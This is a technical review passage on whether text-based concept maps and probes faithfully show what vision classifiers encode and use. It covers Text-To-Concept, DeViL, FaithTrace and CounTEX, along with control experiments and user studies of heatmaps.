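A language model adds its own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied methods in which one language model describes another's internal activations. On six sets of factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B got 64 percent right on average from the text alone, the same as LIT, a method that trains the describing model to read activations.

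In a further experiment, Li and colleagues taught the describing model facts about invented people, which the model under study had never learned. They then gave it that model's activations for texts containing these people's names. A faithful description would include none of the facts, but LIT gave the answers it had been taught to between 12 and 45 percent of the questions, depending on the topic. Each topic had at most ten possible answers, so lucky guesses may explain the lowest figures but hardly the highest. Apparently the describing model got only the name from the activations and added the facts from its own training. DeViL could likewise mention snow when the features encode only a husky, although Li and colleagues tested only language models.

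Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, describe a related effect in captions, which they call "LM runoff". A language model that has written "the beach" may continue with "building a sandcastle" whether or not the image encoder detected a sandcastle. DeViL's map for a single word mostly avoids this, because no words precede the query. But in a map for a longer phrase, the first words can raise the probability of the later ones.

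### Probes that never saw the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tested how well a probe can do without any example of its concept, using the same ResNet-50 and the same 148 kinds of objects as for their localisation maps. For each object, the experiment had four steps:

1. Train an ordinary linear probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it.
2. Run this probe on further images without the object and collect 50 that it wrongly accepts.
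3. Train a second probe with these 50 mistakes as the "positive" images and the original 50 negatives.
4. Test both probes on 100 new images with the object and 100 without it.

The ordinary probes averaged 81 percent accuracy and the second probes 74 percent, where guessing would give 50. A "horse" probe trained without horses was only a little worse than one trained with them, so high accuracy is weak evidence that a probe has found the concept.

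The second probes may have relied on more than backgrounds. If the first probe mistakes a zebra for a horse, the second can learn about manes and hooves from the zebra. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues count any feature as spurious if it predicts the concept without being necessary for it, which includes both pasture and hooves. In their separate test with swapped backgrounds, accuracy fell almost to chance, which is better evidence that the background matters.

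They also compared the directions of the two probes and found an average cosine of 0.62, against 0.44 for the probes for "sink" and "toilet". I would give this less weight than the accuracies, because the two probes share their negative images. Suppose a probe's direction were simply the average of its positives minus the average of its negatives. With pure noise as features, let $a$ and $b$ be the averages of two sets of positives and $c$ the average of the shared negatives. In a space with many dimensions, the three are nearly at right angles and about equally long, so

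$$\cos(a-c,\;b-c)\approx\frac{\|c\|^2}{\sqrt{2}\,\|c\|\cdot\sqrt{2}\,\|c\|}=0.5.$$

Real probes and features are more complicated, but sharing negatives could account for much of the 0.62. The accuracies don't have this problem because they come from new images.

The second probe can also help repair the first. For "car", Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues subtracted the part of the first direction that lay along the second. The images they generated to strongly activate the result contained much less road and vegetation than before.

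### From probes to text translators

The experiment didn't include text translators, but an affine translator is closer to a probe than it looks. Write $\Sigma_{ff}$ for the covariance matrix of the classifier's pooled features and $\Sigma_{fc}$ for the covariances between these features and CLIP's image vectors. If training reaches the minimum of the squared error, then $W=\Sigma_{ff}^{-1}\Sigma_{fc}$, and the vector that Text-To-Concept uses for a query is

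$$We_q=\Sigma_{ff}^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\bar f,\;c\cdot e_q\big).$$

These are exactly the weights of a linear regression from the classifier's features to $c\cdot e_q$, CLIP's score for how well the photo matches the query. A Text-To-Concept map for "snow" is therefore the map of a linear probe trained with CLIP's "snow" scores as labels.

Some differences favour the translator. The probes had about 100,000 weights and 100 training images, so they could separate every training set perfectly and could pick up accidental patterns. Text-To-Concept has 2,048 weights and a constant per query and can draw on more than a million images. Accidental patterns should mostly disappear at that scale, but the link between huskies and snow will remain because it is a real regularity in the photos.

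The translator is at a disadvantage because its labels come from CLIP, whereas people marked the objects for the probes. When Kazmierczak and colleagues tested CLIP, its score for a bird's body part barely depended on whether that part was visible. A translator that predicts such scores perfectly will reproduce their errors.

DeViL has no equivalent formula. Its greater capacity suggests it would be at least as prone to inferring concepts from correlated features, but nobody appears to have repeated the false-positive experiment with it.

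### Controls for the translator

Several controls can narrow down where a concept came from, and none of them is enough alone.

| Control | Explanation that it can rule out | Explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new translator on a backbone with random weights | The image and the translator suffice without a trained classifier | The translator infers the concept from the class |
| Shuffle all training pairs | The map reflects word frequencies or quirks of the network | The same |
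| Shuffle the pairs within each class | The translator infers the concept from the class | It infers the concept from something else that varies within the class |
| Withhold the concept from the translator's training | The translator learned the association from its training pairs | CLIP or the language model already contained the association |
| Change the backbone and keep the captions | The translator produces the concept whatever the features are | The new backbone differs in other ways too |

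Adebayo and colleagues proposed the random-weights test for ordinary attribution maps in 2018. It replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and checks that the map changes. Some maps look convincing without depending on the network's decision, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) gives edge detectors as an example. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found an extreme case. Randomizing the weights of the last three feed-forward layers of a VGG16 network barely changed how maps from the method SplitLRP ranked the pixels.

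If this test keeps the trained text translator in place, the random backbone feeds it vectors unlike any from its training. The map will almost certainly change, so passing the test means little. Training a new translator on the random backbone is more informative. An untrained network still passes on some colours and edges, so the new map for "snow" might highlight anything white. If the new map locates snow as well as the original does, the classifier's training probably contributed little to the original.

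Scoring the two maps against the true location of the snow is better than comparing them with each other. *Playing the network backward* (2026), citing work by Binder and colleagues, warns that similarity scores can stay deceptively high because some of the image's structure survives the random weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the 2018 checks necessary but not sufficient. A map for "snow" that relies on huskies would pass them, since a random backbone doesn't recognise huskies either.

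Shuffling the training pairs gives each image the caption or CLIP vector of another image. Features and targets then have almost no covariance, so an affine translator's $W$ is close to zero and its raw map is nearly flat. Rescaling would still make some spot on the map look bright, so the comparison has to use raw values. With shuffled captions, DeViL could learn only which captions are common overall.

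A shuffle within classes is harder to pass. Each husky photo receives the CLIP vector of another husky photo, so the translator can learn that huskies go with snow but not which husky photos contain snow. In the example with 200 dogs, every husky still scores 0.8. If the features respond to snow, the ordinary translator will separate the glacier from the lawn and the shuffled one won't.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to language models. Its probes predict whether a state from a model's chain of reasoning can recover the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could predict success from a state's position alone. The control probes therefore train on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, with an average AUROC gain of 0.284 for one model and 0.263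 for the other.

A control task for ImageNet could use an invented concept, "blicket", that applies to everything in 500 of the 1,000 classes, chosen at random. ResNet-50 names the right class for about 76 percent of photos. Looking up its answers in the list of blicket classes would give the right label for about 88 percent, because about half of its wrong answers would match the right class's label by chance. A similar score for a real concept that mostly follows the class, such as "has wheels", might show only that the features encode the class.

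Critics of control tasks would object that this result isn't evidence against the translator. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best possible model for Hewitt and Liang's random tags is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) uses a prompted language model as its probe, which reached 74.48 percent on random tags. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that features can't contain what a random task requires. The objection is correct for blickets, because the features do determine the class. The 88 percent is a useful baseline, but it doesn't measure how much the translator made up.

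Withholding means removing every caption that mentions snow or, for Text-To-Concept, every snowy photo. If the map still works, the translator can't have learned it from such pairs. But captions about skiing or winter would keep part of the association, and a language model has already learned about snow in its own training. We learn even less if the map fails. When the describing model of Li and colleagues had not learned about the invented people, it answered none of the questions about them, even though the model under study had learned the answers. A less drastic alternative is to keep the snow but balance the photos, so that huskies appear with snow no more often than other dogs do.

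No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a text translator's maps with a random backbone or shuffled pairs. In the closest work, *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomised the weights of the model behind a different kind of map, which explains the distance between two images' vectors. Most correlations with the original map fell to 0.3 or less, although shuffling one layer alone left a correlation of 0.92. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) ran a control on CLIP itself by querying "a green square" on an image that contained none. The map highlighted a red square and a green circle.

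Researchers still use affine translators without such tests. Yamauchi and colleagues train one in the same way as Moayeri and colleagues, and so does *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026). The latter includes a baseline that picks descriptions at random from a list written for each photo. This shows whether the method selects better than chance, but the random descriptions come from the same list as the method's, and picking them doesn't involve the translator.

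### The same captions with a different backbone

DeViL's comparison of backbones comes closest to a control of this kind. Dani and colleagues used the same captions and language model for each backbone. The CLIP versions located the written word "pizza" in one image, but the ImageNet version did not. In a second image, the CLIP versions also located the word "pirate", written on a stone in an aquarium.

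The ImageNet version didn't connect the letters with the dish, but it can't have failed because it lacked the word. It located a real pizza in another photo, so its translator had learned what pizza looks like in the ResNet's features. This is good evidence that DeViL doesn't place a familiar word on a suitable object regardless of the features.

The small number of images and other differences between the backbones limit how much this proves. Each backbone needs its own translator, and the one for the ImageNet ResNet-50 was weaker overall, with a caption score (CIDEr) of 65.7 compared with 78.4 for CLIP's ResNet-50. The weaker translator might have missed letters that the features did encode.

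A more serious limit is that "pizza" is an easy case. Written words have little to do with ImageNet's classes, so the ResNet had no correlated feature that the translator could use in their place. For "snow", the translator could use the ResNet's husky features. The comparison is therefore evidence against the translator inventing a concept outright, but not against it inferring the concept from related features.

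Merullo and colleagues made a broader comparison, again using captions instead of maps. They connected three image encoders to a frozen language model, each through a single linear layer. They trained these layers on the same 3 million captioned images that DeViL uses. CLIP had learned from captions, an NF-ResNet-50 from ImageNet labels, and BEiT from images without any text. All three passed on properties such as whether an animal was large or small, but BEiT was much worse at exact categories, such as telling a hippo from an elephant. If the captions and the language model had supplied everything, the choice of encoder wouldn't have mattered. They also trained the linear layer on encoders with random weights, which is the informative form of that control. However, the encoders supplied very different numbers of vectors, from 2 for the NF-ResNet-50 to 196 for BEiT.

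A sharper test would change only what the classifier can encode. One could train one ResNet-50 on colour photos and another on greyscale versions of the same photos, then fit a translator to each using CLIP vectors from the colour originals. The greyscale network might still score high for "red" on a fire engine, because fire engines are usually red, but it would be much worse at distinguishing a red car from a green one of the same model. The difference between the two networks would show how much of the map for "red" comes from colour in the features and how much from association.

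### Blank maps and missed concepts

Translators also miss concepts that the features encode. For example, DeViL failed to find the American Staffordshire terrier by its breed name, although CLIP gave the breed a probability of 44 percent. If all 1,000 classes were equally likely, each would get 0.1 percent. The backbone therefore encoded a good deal about the breed that the map didn't show.

Besides the rarity of breed names in DeViL's training captions, the scoring may have contributed, since each token in a long name multiplies its score by a factor below 1. In addition, the 44 percent comes from CLIP's output for the whole photo, while DeViL's map uses the vector from one place at a time. CLIP could therefore use information that is spread across several places and that no single vector fully contains.

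The photo in which DeViL located "aircraft" but not "airplane" is a simpler case. Both queries used the same features, so the difference must come from the translator and the language model. "Airplane" worked in other photos, so DeViL's vocabulary does include the word. Trying several synonyms would catch some of these failures but produce more false alarms.

Affine translators can also miss a concept if it moves the features in different directions in different kinds of images. For example, if snow raises a channel in photos of dogs and lowers it in photos of houses, no single weight on that channel can detect snow in both. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) tests whether changing a concept, such as the number of objects, moves a model's features in the same direction in different kinds of images. For CLIP it nearly always did. For models trained on labels, the direction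 was consistent within one kind of image, but only some concepts kept the same direction across several kinds.

Comparing how a vision model and a text encoder relate words to one another avoids the need for a trained translator, which could add or lose a concept. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) takes a vector for each word from each model, finds the word's ten nearest neighbours in both, and counts how many the two models share. This comparison describes the vocabulary as a whole, so it can't be used to confirm the attribution map for a single photo.

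Missed concepts matter most when someone wants to show that a model lacks a bias. Suppose an auditor suspects that an occupation classifier has learned to recognise headscarves, queries "headscarf", and gets blank maps. As an invented example, say the auditor initially puts the chance that the features encode headscarves at 50 percent. If the translator detects 60 percent of encoded concepts and falsely detects 10 percent of concepts that aren't encoded, the blank result lowers that chance only to $0.2/(0.2+0.45)$, or 31 percent. With the same false alarm rate, a translator that detects 95 percent of encoded concepts would lower it to 5 percent.

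The auditor can estimate the detection rate by testing concepts that the classifier certainly encodes. The classifier's class names are the obvious choice, because class activation maps show where the evidence for each class lies. But class names are probably easier to find than a concept that isn't in the labels. Planting a known bias in a second copy of the classifier, as Nicolson and colleagues did with chest X-rays, gives a more realistic estimate.

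A probe trained on labelled photos of people with and without headscarves is also likely to be more sensitive than a general translator, since it is trained for this one concept. Even a large nonlinear probe is useful for ruling out the concept. Its successes are hard to interpret because it tends to find too much, but if it has plenty of examples and still does no better than chance on new photos, the features probably don't carry the concept.

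## Does the classifier use the concept that the map shows?

Even a perfect translator would show only what information the features carry about snow, not whether the classification layer uses it. Testing that requires changing the concept, either in the photo or in the features, and checking whether the classifier's output changes.

### Readable but unused

A toy backbone has two channels, and the concept vector for "snow" is $v=(0,1)$, so only the second channel carries the concept. For a photo of a husky, the backbone gives (2, 0) at a place on the dog and (1, 3) at a place on the ground. Two classifiers share this backbone but have different weights for "husky".

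| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for "husky" | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Map for "snow" (dog, ground) | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Class map for "husky" (dog, ground) | 2, 1 | 1.6, 2.6 |
| Change in the "husky" score per step along $v$ | 0 | 0.6 |

The last row, $w\cdot v$, is called the directional derivative. Classifier A does not use snow, while classifier B uses it as evidence for a husky. Their maps for "snow" are still identical, because computing them doesn't involve the class weights.

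Overlaying the two kinds of map also doesn't show whether a classifier uses the concept. Classifier A's class map is positive on the ground, where the map for "snow" is brightest, but this is because the ground also happens to activate the first channel.

The same problem would arise with the two classifiers that Zhao and colleagues trained on one frozen backbone, one for shape and one for colour. A translator fitted to that backbone would give both the same map for "red", although only one of them sorts objects by colour.

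### Removing and restoring pixels

Deletion and insertion tests, which Agarwal and colleagues used on CLIP, can also check whether a map shows what an ordinary classifier relies on. Deletion removes the brightest places in the map first, insertion restores them first, and both tests record the probability of the class after each step. The score is the area under the curve of these probabilities, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

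Suppose a classifier gives "tiger cat" a probability of 0.9, and someone removes the photo in four equal steps. The probability might fall to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 with a good map, and to 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0 with a poor one. The areas under these two curves are 0.21 and 0.49.

Dani and colleagues used these tests to compare DeViL with Grad-CAM at three layers of a ResNet-50.

| Layer | Deletion, DeViL | Deletion, Grad-CAM | Insertion, DeViL | Insertion, Grad-CAM |
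|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0.466 | 0.342 | 0.697 | 0.763 |
| 39 | 0.494 | 0.465 | 0.661 | 0.677 |
| 21 | 0.484 | 0.405 | 0.635 | 0.593 |

Grad-CAM did better in five of the six comparisons. Dani and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM uses gradients, which carry more information than activations alone, and that it specialises in the network's own classes. DeViL's maps only show where the features fit a description. A region can fit "tiger cat" without mattering much to the classifier. For example, a paw may matter little if the stripes already decide the answer.

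The comparison has no baseline that ignores the classifier, such as a map that is always brightest in the centre, so it is hard to know how much of DeViL's insertion score of 0.697 comes just from highlighting the main object. Removing pixels also produces pictures unlike any in the training data, so the probability may fall partly because of the holes.

### A mask tests a region, not a word

Insertion and deletion can also test phrases if each phrase is first converted into an image region. Yamauchi and colleagues tested TEXTER, their method that describes a synthetic image of the features behind a decision, by using CLIPSeg, a model that outlines the part of an image matching a text, and then inserting or deleting the outlined regions. On a ResNet-50, TEXTER's phrases scored slightly better than those from two alternatives. They scored 0.490 for insertion and 0.280 for deletion, compared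 with 0.482 and 0.300 for phrases chosen at random from the same list, and 0.481 and 0.308 for Text-To-Concept's phrases.

The small gap may reflect the test more than the phrases. For a photo of a snake, "snake body" and "scaly texture" cover almost the same pixels. Masking those pixels removes both the shape and the scales, so the two phrases get nearly the same score even if the classifier uses only the scales. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* raises this objection, and Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with "cat body" and "striped pattern". Phrases about relations are even harder to test. For two birds called bee eaters, TEXTER gave "pair bonding behavior", which has no region of its own to mask.

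When features inside the network are masked instead of pixels, blanking the vector at a cue's original location may leave the cue's effect intact, because by the late layers information from one location has spread to many others. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) examines at what point in frozen classifiers a cue's original location no longer controls the cue's effect on the prediction.

Yamauchi and colleagues also checked whether TEXTER's synthetic images preserve the classifier's decision. ResNet-50 assigned 83 percent of them to the class it had predicted for the original photo. For a vision transformer, the figure was only 11 percent, but it rose to 99 percent when they separated the model's features with a sparse autoencoder. These results support the view that the synthetic image shows what drives the decision. However, TEXTER still matches that image to a phrase by similarity in CLIP's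 space, without using the classifier.

### FaithTrace: moving the features towards a phrase

FaithTrace, a May 2026 method by the same researchers, adjusts the classifier's features to fit a phrase slightly better and measures how the class score changes. It does not use regions.

It first trains the same affine map from the classifier's features to CLIP as Text-To-Concept. For a photo with the pooled feature $\bar f$ and a phrase with the text vector $e_q$, it then asks which small change to $\bar f$ would raise their cosine fastest. Let $\hat t$ be the translated feature $T(\bar f)$ scaled to length 1, and $s=e_q\cdot\hat t$ the current cosine. The answer is the gradient

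$$v_q=\frac{1}{\|T(\bar f)\|}\,W\big(e_q-s\,\hat t\,\big).$$

FaithTrace scales this direction to length 1, which gives $\hat v_q$. If $g_c$ is the score of class $c$ before the softmax, also called the class logit, a small step $\epsilon$ changes it by

$$g_c(\bar f+\epsilon\,\hat v_q)-g_c(\bar f)\approx\epsilon\,\nabla g_c(\bar f)\cdot\hat v_q .$$

The product $\nabla g_c\cdot\hat v_q$ is again the directional derivative. For a linear classification layer, the gradient is the row of class weights $w^c$.

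Each photo has 130 short candidate phrases. A language model generates 100 from the predicted class name, and a vision-language model generates the other 30 from the photo. FaithTrace ranks the phrases by their directional derivative and returns the highest. For a photo of a magpie, Text-To-Concept and TEXTER both returned "foraging behavior", which had a slightly negative derivative, while FaithTrace returned "shiny black beak".

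The directional derivative describes only a tiny step, so the researchers also computed *influence curves*, which follow the same direction further. They moved the features by 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 percent of their length, and measured the classifier's confidence in its answer as

$$q_c=\sigma\Big(g_c-\max_{j\neq c}g_j\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The insertion curve shows how much $q_c$ rises when the features move towards the phrase. The deletion curve shows how much it falls when they move away.

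Subtracting the strongest competing score guards against phrases that raise several classes alike, since these don't affect the choice between them.

### How often did a phrase point against the predicted class?

The researchers tested the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photos. The table gives the share of photos for which the top phrase had a negative directional derivative, meaning that a small step towards the phrase lowered the predicted class's score. The two DINO networks were pretrained without labels.

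| Backbone | Random phrase | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER | FaithTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.0% | 43.8% | 30.9% | 3.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 85.5% | 39.0% | 25.4% | 3.6% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 35.4% | 29.9% | 2.3% |
| ViT | 62.1% | 42.1% | 27.4% | 0.7% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 78.7% | 48.7% | 62.5% | 4.2% |

The strangest result is in the first column, where moving towards a random phrase usually lowered the predicted class's score, even though the phrase came from a list written to describe that class.

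Part of the reason may be how FaithTrace defines the direction. Raising a cosine turns the features towards the phrase and so away from whatever else they contain. Suppose the translator changes nothing, the features are (3, 4), and the phrase has the text vector (1, 0). The direction $\hat v_q$ is then (0.8, −0.6), and for a class with the weights (1, 2), the directional derivative is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4. But adding only the concept would raise the class's score, because the class has a positive weight on the first channel. A negative derivative therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier treats the concept as evidence against the class.

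FaithTrace's own failures also show that something about the photo, and not just the phrase, must influence the derivative's sign. Because FaithTrace picks the phrase with the highest derivative, its top phrase can have a negative derivative only if all 130 phrases do. On ResNet-18, if each phrase independently had an 83 percent chance of a negative derivative, this would happen for fewer than one photo in ten billion. It happened for nearly 4 percent of photos.

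The ranking of the methods is still informative, since the comparison uses the same measure and the same photos for all of them. But Text-To-Concept's figure of 44 percent probably overstates how often its phrases describe evidence against the prediction.

The influence curves show how large the effects were. The values below are for the top three phrases on ResNet-50, summed over the six step sizes.

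| Measure | Random phrases | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER | FaithTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.0018 | 0.0002 | 0.0099 | 0.0323 |
| Deletion | 0.0090 | 0.0096 | 0.0220 | 0.0479 |

Text-To-Concept's phrases had about as much influence as random ones. This is fairly direct evidence that a good match between features and text doesn't show what a classifier relies on. FaithTrace did much better, but even its phrases changed the classifier's confidence by less than one percentage point per step on average. Many of these predictions may have been so confident that small changes hardly affected them. On 100 misclassified photos, FaithTrace's sums rose to 0.138 for insertion and 0.173 for deletion.

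### Two limits of FaithTrace

FaithTrace chooses its phrases by the directional derivative, which is the same quantity that the negative rates measure, so it was bound to win that comparison. The influence curves are a somewhat more independent test because they use larger steps and compare classes, but they follow the same directions.

The more serious limit is that every direction still passes through the translator. Take the classifier whose only feature is 1 for huskies and 0 for other dogs, and whose translator has learned that huskies usually stand in snow. The only way to make this feature fit "snow" better is to raise it, which also raises the score for "husky". FaithTrace would report a strong positive influence for "snow", although the classifier can't detect snow.

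This possibility affects the method's most interesting example. Both ResNet-type and transformer classifiers make mistakes that might come from the background. In one case, a classifier labeled a photo of a jay "little blue heron". Text-To-Concept and TEXTER gave phrases that fit many birds, such as "bird in motion". FaithTrace gave "wetland habitat", and most of the training photos for the heron show wetlands. The researchers conclude that the classifier relied on the background. However, the translator also learned from ImageNet photos, so it could have connected heron-like features with wetlands by itself. Placing the same jay in front of a different background would help separate the two explanations.

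The researchers checked what some of the directions represent in the classifier. They moved a photo's features a long way in the direction for a phrase and generated an image to match the result. For "perched on rock", the image contained rock-like textures, which a direction made only of bird features would be unlikely to produce. This check could expose the husky problem, because if the direction for "snow" had that problem, the image would contain more husky and no snow. A few examples can't show how often the check works.

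### A "dog" direction without a translator

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues ran a similar test without a text translator. ImageNet has well over 100 dog breeds but no class called "dog". If a ResNet-50 uses a general concept of dogs, moving its features in the direction that represents the concept should raise the scores of the dog breeds more than those of other classes.

They took the direction $v$ from the weights of a linear probe for "dog". They also tried other ways of finding $v$, such as subtracting the average features of the photos without dogs from those of the photos with them. For every photo $x$ in a set of dog photos and every class $k$, they computed

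$$S_k(x)=\nabla p_k\big(f(x)\big)\cdot v,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of the class. They then counted how often $S_k$ was positive. For dog breeds this happened about 70 percent of the time, compared with close to 50 percent for most other classes, which is what they would expect from an irrelevant concept. All the ways of finding the direction gave similar patterns.

This is better evidence that the classifier uses the concept than any map for "dog", because it involves the classifier's output and no outside source of words. But the result is modest. The 70 percent is how often a small step helped, and a negligible increase counts as much as a large one. The direction may also represent more than dogs, because some of the ordinary probes' directions also favoured primates. This effect was weaker for probes with the same weights at every place.

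In several late layers, the "dog" directions had no clear effect on dog breeds. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that these directions didn't represent "dog" well. They doubt that the probes had trouble separating the photos, since concepts usually become easier to separate in later layers. Either way, a direction can separate photos with dogs from photos without them and still have little effect on the dog-breed classes.

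"Dog" is also a favourable case because the breed labels determine it. Testing "smile" the same way would reveal more about concepts that the labels leave out, but it would need a class that should depend on smiling.

### Text-guided counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer. *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space*, by Kim, Oh and colleagues, introduced CounTEX, which expresses that change in words.

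For each concept, CounTEX takes the CLIP vector of a phrase such as "A photo of striped object" and subtracts the vector of "A photo of object". The difference $d_i$, scaled to length 1, stands for "striped". The subtraction removes much of what all such phrases have in common, which FaithTrace's direction doesn't do. CounTEX then translates the photo's features into CLIP's space, adds an amount $a_i$ of each concept, translates the result back, and lets the rest of the classifier finish:

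$$y=f_{\text{top}}\Big(g_{\text{inv}}\big(g_{\text{proj}}(\bar f)+\textstyle\sum_i a_i d_i\big)\Big).$$

Here $g_{\text{proj}}$ and $g_{\text{inv}}$ are the two translators and $f_{\text{top}}$ is the final part of the classifier. An optimiser adjusts the amounts until the classifier's answer becomes the chosen target class, while keeping most amounts small. Changing one classifier's answer from lion to leopard required more "dotted" and "polka-dotted" and less "hair".

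This addresses the choice between two classes, which a single class score can't. But the amounts describe only one way of changing the answer, and another mixture of concepts might work equally well. The translators are small nonlinear networks and lose some information. For ResNet-50, the squared error was 21 percent of the vector's squared length when translating to CLIP and 23 percent when translating back. Two different photos of the same class differ by about 70 percent on this measure, so the translations preserve a good deal of information about the individual photo.

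Kim and colleagues tested the explanations against two datasets that list the attributes of each class. An explanation of how to change the classifier's prediction from polar bear to zebra should rank "stripe" high and "snow" low. For a ResNet-50 trained on animals, CounTEX reached an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.58 for an earlier method that used concept vectors from example photos. This test assumes that the classifier distinguishes the animals by their listed attributes. If it told them apart by some quirk of the photographs, a correct explanation would score poorly.

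A single example provides more convincing evidence. A classifier built on CLIP mistook a hippopotamus for a rhinoceros, and according to CounTEX, the photo needed more "water" and less "field". When Kim and colleagues used an image editor to replace only the background with water, the classifier gave the right answer. In the training photos, rhinoceroses usually stood in fields and hippopotamuses often appeared with water.

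The edit tests whether the classifier uses the concept by changing the photo itself, so the result doesn't depend on a translator having matched the features to the right word. An edited photo of the jay could settle the question about wetlands in the same way. The test still needs to control for any slight changes the editor may have made to the animal. A background with neither water nor grass would also show whether the water mattered or whether removing the field was enough.

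*UNBOX* (2026) searches for words using only the classifier's outputs, not its features. It repeatedly rewrites a text prompt to find visual patterns that raise the probability of a class. It found typing at a keyboard for "space bar" and background vegetation for "daisy". Such a search can suggest which phrases to test in a particular photo.

### Do heatmaps help people notice a misleading cue?

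A map can highlight a misleading cue. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a classifier that learned to treat a white square in a picture's corner as a sign of an automobile. On pictures with the square, the brightest place in the Grad-CAM map was in that corner 100 percent of the time. For a saliency map, which shows how strongly the score responds to each pixel, the figure was 96 percent. On pictures without the square, the figures were 92 and 56 percent.

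The textbook recommends Grad-CAM as the more robust detector. But someone looking at a picture without the square would see an unexplained highlight on an empty corner. Only user studies can show whether people draw the right conclusion from a map.

*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), the newest study, tested maps for text queries. Each of its 200 participants saw 31 heatmaps of photos that contained at least two objects, and had to work out which object the hidden query named. This tests whether a map responds to its query, so a participant could get every answer right without learning what any classifier relies on. To test whether a classifier uses a concept, a study would have to compare maps for "snow" from a classifier that relies on snow with maps from one that doesn't. If the two shared a backbone, like classifiers A and B, their maps would be identical and participants could do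 no better than chance at telling them apart.

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) asked people to find misleading concepts in two models designed to be interpretable. One model presented its concepts as image patches and the other as words, with some suspicious candidates added to the list. The instructions warned participants about shortcuts, such as recognising wolves by the snow. Participants could see which concepts each model relied on, and had to judge only whether those concepts were legitimate. A map for "snow" from an ordinary classifier does not show whether the classifier relies on snow.

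*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis on explaining vision models, reports a much larger experiment in which 1,150 participants tried to learn to predict a classifier's answers. During training, one group saw explanations, one saw none, and a control group saw heatmaps of whatever stands out in an image, computed without the classifier. The control group predicted the classifier's answers less accurately than the group that saw no heatmaps. A map that looks reasonable but is unrelated to the classifier's decision can therefore be worse than no map. Open-vocabulary maps carry a similar risk, because they can look just as reasonable when the classifier ignores the concept.

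Earlier studies planted the misleading cue. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, judged whether a dog-breed classifier was reliable. Only some knew that there might be misleading signals. They saw heatmaps, results from a concept-vector method, the most relevant training photos, or no explanation. The researchers concluded that such explanations may not reveal a misleading cue that the user doesn't already suspect. This matters especially for open-vocabulary maps, because a user has to think of a cue such as "snow" before typing it in.

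*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) assessed the quality of the maps separately from the judgement of the people reading them. The researchers placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, then trained a classifier on these images. The maps highlighted the backgrounds. In one comparison, their similarity to the correct answer ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, while random noise scored almost zero. Most participants noticed that the maps didn't highlight what they had expected, but were still unsure whether to trust the classifier.
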